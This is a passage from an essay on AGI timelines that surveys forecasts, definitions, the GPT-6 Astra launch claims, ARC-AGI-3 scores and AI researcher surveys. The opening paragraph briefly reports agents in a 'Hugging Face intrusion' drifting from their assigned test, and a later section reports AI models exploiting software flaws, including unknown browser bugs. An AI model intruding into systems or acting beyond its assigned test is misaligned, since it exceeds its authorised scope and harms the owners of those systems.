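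AI agents still seem to coordinate badly, though nobody knows how far AI is from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, but those agents are now old. More recently, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an open mathematical problem. Its researcher Noam Brown said he wouldn't give the number of agents even 10 percent of the credit, according to Infobae. The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence of better coordination, since hundreds of agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to. But they also got in each other's way and drifted from the test they were supposed to be taking.

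The model contains no dates, and Imas and colleagues stress that its scenarios are not forecasts. They chose the formula for firm size partly for convenience, so its numbers are only illustrative. They also model skill and coordination as separate, although an AI that got better at planning and explaining would probably improve at both. The model compares economies after firms have adjusted, which leaves out the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor think adjustment will take. Slow adjustment could make the model's sudden jumps gradual.

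Narayanan's view still conflicts with the model. He says that the economic potential of AI is already present and is "not gated by capability". If AI stopped improving tomorrow, he would still expect it to transform the economy over a couple of decades. In the model, AI below the coordination threshold could lower wages and rearrange jobs, but it would never produce the giant AI firms. A forecaster who finds the model convincing should therefore estimate when AI will cross that threshold, though few benchmarks measure coordination.

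### What long timelines leave open

A forecaster can expect slow economic change and still expect baby AGI early. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's newest model when they wrote their essay, would arguably count as AGI but would probably fail badly at many real tasks. That roughly matches the definition of baby AGI. In the keynote, Narayanan agrees that AGI is already here if the term means AI that could eventually transform the economy.

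Narayanan's doubts about mature AGI extend to the capability itself. He thinks humanlike AI is still a very long way off, partly because today's systems can't improve their understanding of a problem while they work on it, as a person does by sleeping on it. He offers this as a hypothesis that needs testing. If he is right, mature AGI will be late however quickly businesses adopt AI. Otherwise, it could arrive in a laboratory while most offices still use older models.

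His doubts about superintelligence depend partly on whom AI is compared with. He argues that people's performance is mostly limited by their learning and tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so AI working alone has to compete with people who are using AI. He hopes those people will do better. This doesn't rule out baby ASI or even Google DeepMind's version of ASI, which only has to outperform experts with the technology of 2010. But he also thinks people are already close to the limit of what is possible in a surprising number of tasks, such as weather forecasting, where chaos makes precise predictions a year ahead impossible. That is an argument against mature ASI whomever AI is compared with, at least in those tasks.

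Alexander's forecasts show that a forecaster can expect the later stages to arrive early and still expect a long delay before AI is widely used in the economy. So when a forecaster says that AI won't transform the economy until the 2040s, it helps to ask separately when they expect each stage to exist in a laboratory.

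## Forecasts that expect superintelligence from a new kind of AI

The date a forecaster gives for a stage also depends on which kind of AI they expect to reach it. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from large language models and expects each of its milestones to lead to the next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different and much cheaper kind of AI, possibly with almost no warning.

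### Brain in a box

Byrnes's test for AGI resembles the one that Huang said AI had passed, but is much harder. An AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares language models to people who could do parts of this work but needed angels to keep stepping in and assigning tasks. Real people manage without angels, so some learning method must be capable of the whole job. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a fairly simple method of this kind that nobody has worked out yet.

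An AI built with this method would differ from language models mainly in being able to learn a new job by itself. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to a task such as industrial design, and people who expect language models to become AGI assume that other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks neither will be necessary, because copies of a brain-like AI could learn new jobs as humans do. All 8 billion people have essentially the same brain design, and any of them can start learning industrial design, or get much better at piloting an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without a research project to prepare them.

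Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. This makes them useful quickly but, in Byrnes's view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doesn't think a language model would invent grammar if its training data contained none.

Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4 in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence once they knew how. The guess is one of the weakest parts of the forecast because it depends on what the brain computes, and he accepts that nobody knows how the cortex works.

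### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes estimates that getting from a method that seems irrelevant to one that produces superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He reckons that the same progress would take millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even one million would take 10,000 researchers a century, so the scenario can fit the work into a short period only because AI does most of it.

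Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks most of the work comes earlier. A brain-like AI can't copy human-level understanding from text, so it has to build that understanding itself. Anything that stopped it from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from using language or doing useful research. A brain-like AI also has to compete with language models, so few people will notice it until it does something those models can't. His analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more.

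In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals effort divided by difficulty. The AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff because automated researchers will supply enormous effort, whereas Byrnes expects one because little difficulty will remain. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

Byrnes thinks going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most. At the fastest, a single training run might pass both thresholds in the same week, with baby AGI and mature AGI as brief moments in that run. Even if those stages lasted for months, the public might never see them, because the developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips and their engineers would achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the new kind of AI. He also thinks such an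 AI could survive without people after very little preparation, whereas Cotra and Lee expect self-sufficiency to require years or decades of building.

In mid-2025 Byrnes said the new method was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means roughly 2030 to 2050. He is unsure of these dates. Language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so he won't rule out superintelligence by 2030, though he doubts anyone will build it that soon.

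### Whether weaker versions would come first

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers would have a weaker version of the new method before a complete one. They would probably combine it with language models, which would make progress more continuous. They would also run it on huge clusters long before it was efficient enough for a gaming card. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence with that little computing power, somebody would use far more to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

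He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Once AI matches top humans, he expects a tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, a climb like the one he describes in Go, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times more computing power. Even if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues estimate is the current rate, that increase would take about four and a half years.

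Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will exist but expects them to be unimpressive, because a brain-like AI that lacks an essential part won't do anything language models can't. Another commenter objected that evolution built the brain through small changes that were each useful. If the brain's method combines, say, 20 innovations, each might be hard to find and might make AI somewhat smarter. But an engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

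In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of training language models less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the switch to the Transformer, the network design they are built on. A widely cited estimate, that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, would imply a factor of about 4,000 over the same eight years. Byrnes thinks this estimate mostly reflects two one-time changes: the switch to the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against its training data. The benefits of both grow as models get bigger, and the estimate includes that growth as if it were new progress. If researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, a new one could mature quickly too. Byrnes considers this history fairly weak evidence and points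 out that he has never trained a language model.

Greenblatt's account seems more likely, mainly because AI companies already have enormous data centres and strong reasons to use them to test promising but inefficient methods. The middle stages would then be visible, though they might still be short.

### Whether language models can originate ideas

Byrnes's claim that language models lack something essential is hard to test because it doesn't specify what they will fail to do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on existential risk, is more specific. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he argues that the ability to look for is having ideas "originarily", meaning that a mind forms them itself instead of copying them. The ideas needn't be new to the world. A child largely works out what a chair is before learning the word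 "chair", whereas a language model gets the concept from people's writing.

Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. He argues that human writing won't supply the missing ideas, because mathematicians publish proofs and leave out the false starts and half-formed thoughts that led to them. He therefore spreads his forecast over a long period, with a chance of about 1 percent or less by the end of 2030. He compares extrapolating from language models to seeing carriages pulled by one, two, four and then eight horses and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful through other inventions.

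Demski started with a 50 to 60 percent chance of superintelligence by about 2030. He thought language models were already slightly creative. He cited a model that researchers had trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and that could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had merely attached a label to something it could already represent. Demski worried that this was a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, which counts as creative only what AI hasn't done yet.

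Demski also argued that AI research may not need much creativity from AI. A professor can have a vision for an AI system that takes graduate students 30 years to build. If language models could do the building in a few weeks, people could test all the neglected ideas and combine the good ones. But he concluded that superintelligence before 2030 would require either one or two more major changes in training or enough progress from scaling before the money ran out. He lowered his estimate to 30 percent, and he expects the annual chance to fall after 2030 because companies can't keep increasing their spending so quickly.

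### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Benson-Tilsen predicted that within a few years language models probably wouldn't produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match their 2025 performance with 1/300 of the training data. Mathematics has since become the best test of the first two predictions.

In 2025 Demski found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, there was usually a basic error hidden in the proof, often an assumption of what it was supposed to prove. By February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. Willison quotes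 him celebrating an advance in "creative problem solving". That summer, an internal OpenAI model solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried.

The September results were more striking. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI's 10,000 agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that a language model found a complex structure that mathematicians had long sought on the six-dimensional sphere. Other mathematicians were also working on Navier–Stokes, so people asked where the agents' ideas came from. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the rival work and says the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the rivals'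 use of its products helped improve its models.

These results make it hard to argue that language models only recombine textbook answers, and Benson-Tilsen's prediction about insightful science now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. His prediction about concepts could still be right. The complex structure that a model found on the six-sphere is a new object, but mathematicians had defined the concept of a complex structure long before.

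In the discussion of his mid-2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes partly explains how a model could solve new problems without new ideas. If a proof takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that has only imitated people and gets each step right 10 percent of the time will practically never finish it. If practice with automatically checked answers raises its success rate to 95 percent per step, it will finish about 36 percent of the time, using only steps it could already do.

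Byrnes still thinks there is a kind of figuring out that language models will never do. He contrasts their results with the 200 years in which mathematicians built modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human ideas about Go in a 72-hour training run. Hardly any human mathematician would meet that standard alone. Benson-Tilsen's standard is fairer, and people could check it by seeing how often mathematicians adopt definitions that AI introduced. If they start to do so regularly, the case that language models lack some ability will be much weaker.

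### Whether a new method means a long wait

Even if language models can't become AGI, a kind of AI that can may arrive soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, or until about 2035. Modern deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is 16 years old, so the median estimate for an advance as important as deep learning is 2042.

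One formula that reproduces Alexander's figures puts the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next advance at *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*), where *T* is the number of years since the last such advance. For an advance comparable to the Transformer, *T* is 9, which gives a 25 percent chance that the next one comes within three years and a 25 percent chance that it takes more than 27. For an advance comparable to deep learning, *T* is 16, and the same chances apply to a wait of less than about five years and a wait of more than 48. The formula doesn't address whether one advance would be enough. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so much and AI will increasingly help them.

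A new method might also spread faster than the Transformer did. Five years passed between the Transformer's invention and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. Alexander expects that if language models stop improving, companies will turn to new methods and progress will continue at about the same rate. Extrapolating from language models could then give the right date for AGI even if AGI isn't a language model. This is plausible if the new method builds on language models, but Byrnes expects the new method to start almost from scratch and then overtake them.

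Language models might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it, and in 2025 he expected them to remain research tools like Google or programming software. That comparison no longer fits well, because agents now do much of the work in AI research. He also says he doesn't much care who finds the method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for safety research, but it matters for forecasting who finds the method, because if language models can do the search, the date of superintelligence depends partly on when they automate AI research.

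### Two lines of development on one scale

The four stages describe levels of ability, but people who use them to forecast usually assume that AI will move through them along one continuous path. Genewein and colleagues partly allow for a break in that path by including a paradigm change among their pathways to ASI. Byrnes thinks a baby AGI built from language models may not lead to mature ASI at all. Language models could stay at that stage for years, becoming cheaper and more common, while the kind of AI that later becomes superintelligent is still an obscure research project with much lower ability.

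*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 set of scenarios for AI progress, includes the related possibility that language models might automate research on language models without being able to become AGI. A company could then pass the coding milestone from *AI 2027* and improve its models much faster, but still need a different method to reach the later milestones.

In these forecasts, a long gap between two stages can include a fast takeoff. Suppose language models count as baby AGI in 2026, and a brain-like AI goes from irrelevant to mature ASI between 2039 and 2040. The stages are 14 years apart, but the AI that becomes superintelligent does so in one year. Someone who expected gradual progress over the 14 years would get less warning than they expected.

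If baby AGI arrives three years early, forecasters who expect language models to lead to superintelligence should usually expect it earlier too. Those who agree with Byrnes that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI should hardly change their date, unless they think better language models will help find the new method.

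## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Some influential people in the industry think language models have already reached AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, so others could check their claims only against their own definitions.

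### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Despite his slogan, Brockman wouldn't declare Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf, Android Authority reports, but he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, held just before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

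Earlier in 2026 he had come closer to offering a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He expected its abilities to still be jagged, but thought that even at its weakest it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This resembles Mollick's definition and is specific enough to compare with Astra's results.

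Huang's post was mostly about hardware. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that he credited more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips for Astra's training and said another 400,000 would soon come online. He had an obvious commercial interest in claiming that AGI had arrived, though that doesn't make the claim false. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

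### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test. For two of the best-known proposals, its comparison table gives no direct result for Astra and relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built the machine.

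Astra's strongest direct result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. But nobody had tested it on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society concluded the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is AGI. This leaves the question open, because Astra might still do well on the untested abilities.

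Some of the proposed tests don't suit a language model. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, so it needs a body. Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether AI can do the jobs people are paid for, which is close to OpenAI's charter definition of AGI and has some of the same ambiguities.

The AGI Society also included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus said in comments on the launch, quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. If so, failing those tasks would be good evidence against baby ASI but not against mature AGI.

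The comparison also treats Astra separately from OpenAI's other models, so it doesn't credit Astra with finding the Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is useful evidence because it tests whether an AI can learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes environments in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored below 1 percent.

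Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in an adapted one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the setups differ in what the model can carry over from one request to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

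The results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was the main difficulty. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level, even with reasoning turned off. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI had already used similar settings to raise an earlier model's score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, which led François Chollet, who created the benchmark, to discuss which setups are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects tools that developers build for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. By this rule, the adapted score is legitimate. It better reflects what a customer would get, while the standard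 score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra didn't do.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

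But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, quoted by Information Age, argues that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. The results of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition support him. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team's open-source system, which can run offline, scored 72.56 percent. The competition had its own conditions, so this score is only loosely comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent. Still, an AI can apparently do well at these games without being able to do most office work.

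In November, OpenAI's next public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8 percent on the older ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The perfect score again came from the adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the model. ARC Prize also lists 99.09 percent for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore no longer show which leading model is closest to AGI, at least when the models keep their reasoning.

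### Ten abilities and the problem of memory

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, proposes a much broader test. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Its test uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. The test covers ten of these abilities, each worth 10 points, and an AI that scored all 100 points would be AGI.

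ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* reports these scores for two of OpenAI's earlier models:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory, memory retrieval and speed (out of 30) | 9 | 11 |
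| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total can hide a serious weakness, and so would an average of Google DeepMind's ten faculties. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise this problem and compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

The scores are from 2025, and Astra is clearly better than GPT-5 at several of these abilities. Whether it would still get zero for storing long-term memories depends largely on whether notes count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and his co-authors are sceptical of such aids, arguing that a long working context and a search tool can disguise the lack of a real memory.

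Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether an AI keeps its memories in its network or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts as people expect. He seems right in principle, because the four stages compare only what AI can do. But notes preserve some kinds of learning better than others. A new employee can write down a client's address, but would find it much harder to write down the judgement gained from a year of dealing with clients. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts observed Astra learning only within a single session. An AI that had to relearn judgement of this kind in every session wouldn't match a skilled person in most long-term jobs.

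### The case for baby AGI

Baby AGI only has to do much of the cognitive work that humans do, with people filling clear gaps. Astra does well by this standard. Axios describes demonstrations in which it formatted a contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out circuit boards and draft tax returns. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman considers this ability to operate ordinary software the start of the AGI era because the AI no longer needs a special connection to each program.

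Astra also seems to need less guidance than earlier models. Over the year, OpenAI's staff had written detailed instructions to show their models how the company does things. Brockman told Stratechery that some of these instructions now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself.

Forrester's analysts call Astra an early and barely competent AGI. They say it can learn, collaborate and build its own tools, but they found its collaboration unreliable and expect people to supervise it closely. Their description closely matches that of baby AGI.

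One objection is that Astra learns too inefficiently. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people despite having read far less. This is a reasonable objection to calling Astra humanlike, but not to calling it baby AGI, because it concerns how the model acquired its abilities.

It's less clear that Astra was the first baby AGI. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, OpenAI reports 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was much better than its predecessor at some tasks, but Claude had also passed any threshold on this index that Astra passed. Brockman's suggestion that the previous model might have been AGI is therefore quite plausible if he means baby AGI.

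### What counts against mature AGI

Mature AGI has to match skilled people in practically all cognitive work, reliably and without help. OpenAI's own results suggest that Astra falls well short:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same kind of test, using flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
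| OSWorld 2.0: operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam: realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench: automating workflows with several steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Astra scores much higher in mathematics than in routine professional work. Its results for computer use and workflow automation also fall short of the test Brockman suggested earlier in the year, that an AI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, since it fails more than half of AutomationBench. The percentages don't show how skilled people would score, and some people might also do badly, so they are better evidence that Astra is unreliable than that it is worse than a typical worker.

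Astra's score of 100 percent on the older set of software flaws can mislead, because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI made the newer test for that reason, and Astra scored 39 percent on it. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, although the newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit. But 39 percent is about seven times what Astra's predecessor scored, so most of the improvement can't be memorisation.

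GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the first Astra, but Mowshowitz found that it still has trouble working out what users want. OpenAI's October figures for research tasks suggest that people still have to fill large gaps.

### Superhuman results in narrow fields

OpenAI's models have produced mathematical results that look superhuman. One of Astra's results concerns small gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. The model also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years.

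Astra may also exceed most experts in computer security. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's browser.

These results are stronger evidence of general ability than a chess program's victories, because research mathematics and security require many different skills. They suggest the models are close to baby ASI in parts of both fields, and the Navier–Stokes proof suggests the best internal models may be further ahead. But both fields, like coding, give AI quick feedback, and a baby ASI would also have to excel in fields where good feedback takes years.

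## What happens to forecasts when the milestone changes or is held fixed

People who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI often define AGI differently, and the same may be true of people who disagree about when AGI will arrive. If disputes over dates were mostly about definitions, each person would give very different dates for different milestones, but people forecasting the same milestone would roughly agree. Changing a milestone, or just its wording, can indeed move the median forecast by decades, but people who agree on the milestone can still give dates that are decades apart.

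Many comparisons can't separate these effects because the milestone and the people both change. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among forecasters who took part in a survey about AI progress in 2025. A large survey of AI researchers put "high-level machine intelligence" at 2047. The earlier date is for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, while the later one also covers physical tasks. The respondents differed too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 forecasters as fairly junior people with "short-ish" timelines, whom the organisers found mainly through X and a newsletter. The two dates alone don't show how much of the 17-year gap comes from including physical tasks and how much from who answered.

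### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using nearly identical questions. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had recently published in six leading venues. According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, this was 15 percent of those contacted, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

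The survey asked about two similar milestones instead of AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions came with instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

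Each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. The gap was much smaller at 10 percent, which the average reached in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

The same pattern appears in every wave:

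| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the newest wave of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The wave covers 1,580 researchers and probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on.

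### Why two similar conditions got such different dates

The gap is puzzling because an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. Machines that could do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts asked each researcher about only one milestone, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

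A LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee, *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, examines several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. The writer's best guess is that people read "task" too narrowly. A task may sound short and well specified, such as translating a text, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities.

The earlier questions could have encouraged this reading. People in the HLMI group first gave dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a hit song. The other group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

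Respondents may also have included physical work in "occupations" but not in "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instruction, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in a preprint of the survey report. The second mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which the question explicitly excluded. But either explanation could account for the whole gap only if researchers expected robotics or adoption to take more than 50 years after AI had mastered everything else, and Scott Alexander's median for the diffusion gap is only ten years.

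Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a researcher who expected a catastrophe might give a later date for full automation. According to the LessWrong post, few respondents are likely to have read the wording that closely. One commenter on the post suspects that some people resist the idea of full automation because it would include managers and political leaders, which would amount to AI taking over.

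Finally, many respondents may not have had a consistent forecast. Their combined answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were asked for a year, but 34 years away when they were asked for the probability of HLMI by particular years. The survey's estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the median researcher's answer to another question implies a 60 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions by 2077. That is 39 years before the survey's date for machines being able to do every occupation.

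The most plausible explanation seems to be the narrow reading of "task" combined with the influence of the preceding questions. The exact size of the gap means little, because 2116 is an extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates within about 50 years, and the shape of the fitted curve determined their probabilities for later dates. The curve also assumes that everyone thinks the milestone will eventually arrive. It's safer to read 2116 as "much later, or perhaps never".

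The choice still matters, because news stories and academic papers usually report only the HLMI date. "Researchers expect AGI by 2047" and "researchers expect AGI by 2116" would both be fair headlines for the same survey. Combining the answers to both questions gives 2073, according to the LessWrong post, which cites Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). But if people understood the questions differently, the combined date doesn't describe any particular milestone.

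The researchers' experience of their own fields gives one reason to prefer the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their field had come while they worked in it. At the same rate of progress, the fields would reach human level in a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only rough support, because AI could reach human level in each field separately without combining the abilities in one system.

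### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus's "weakly general" and "general" AI questions use different milestones. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize and score 90 percent on a common-sense test that uses ambiguous pronouns. The system also has to reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the whole first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

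For "general" AI, the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also average 90 percent on exam questions from many fields, solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model car when given a suitable robot body.

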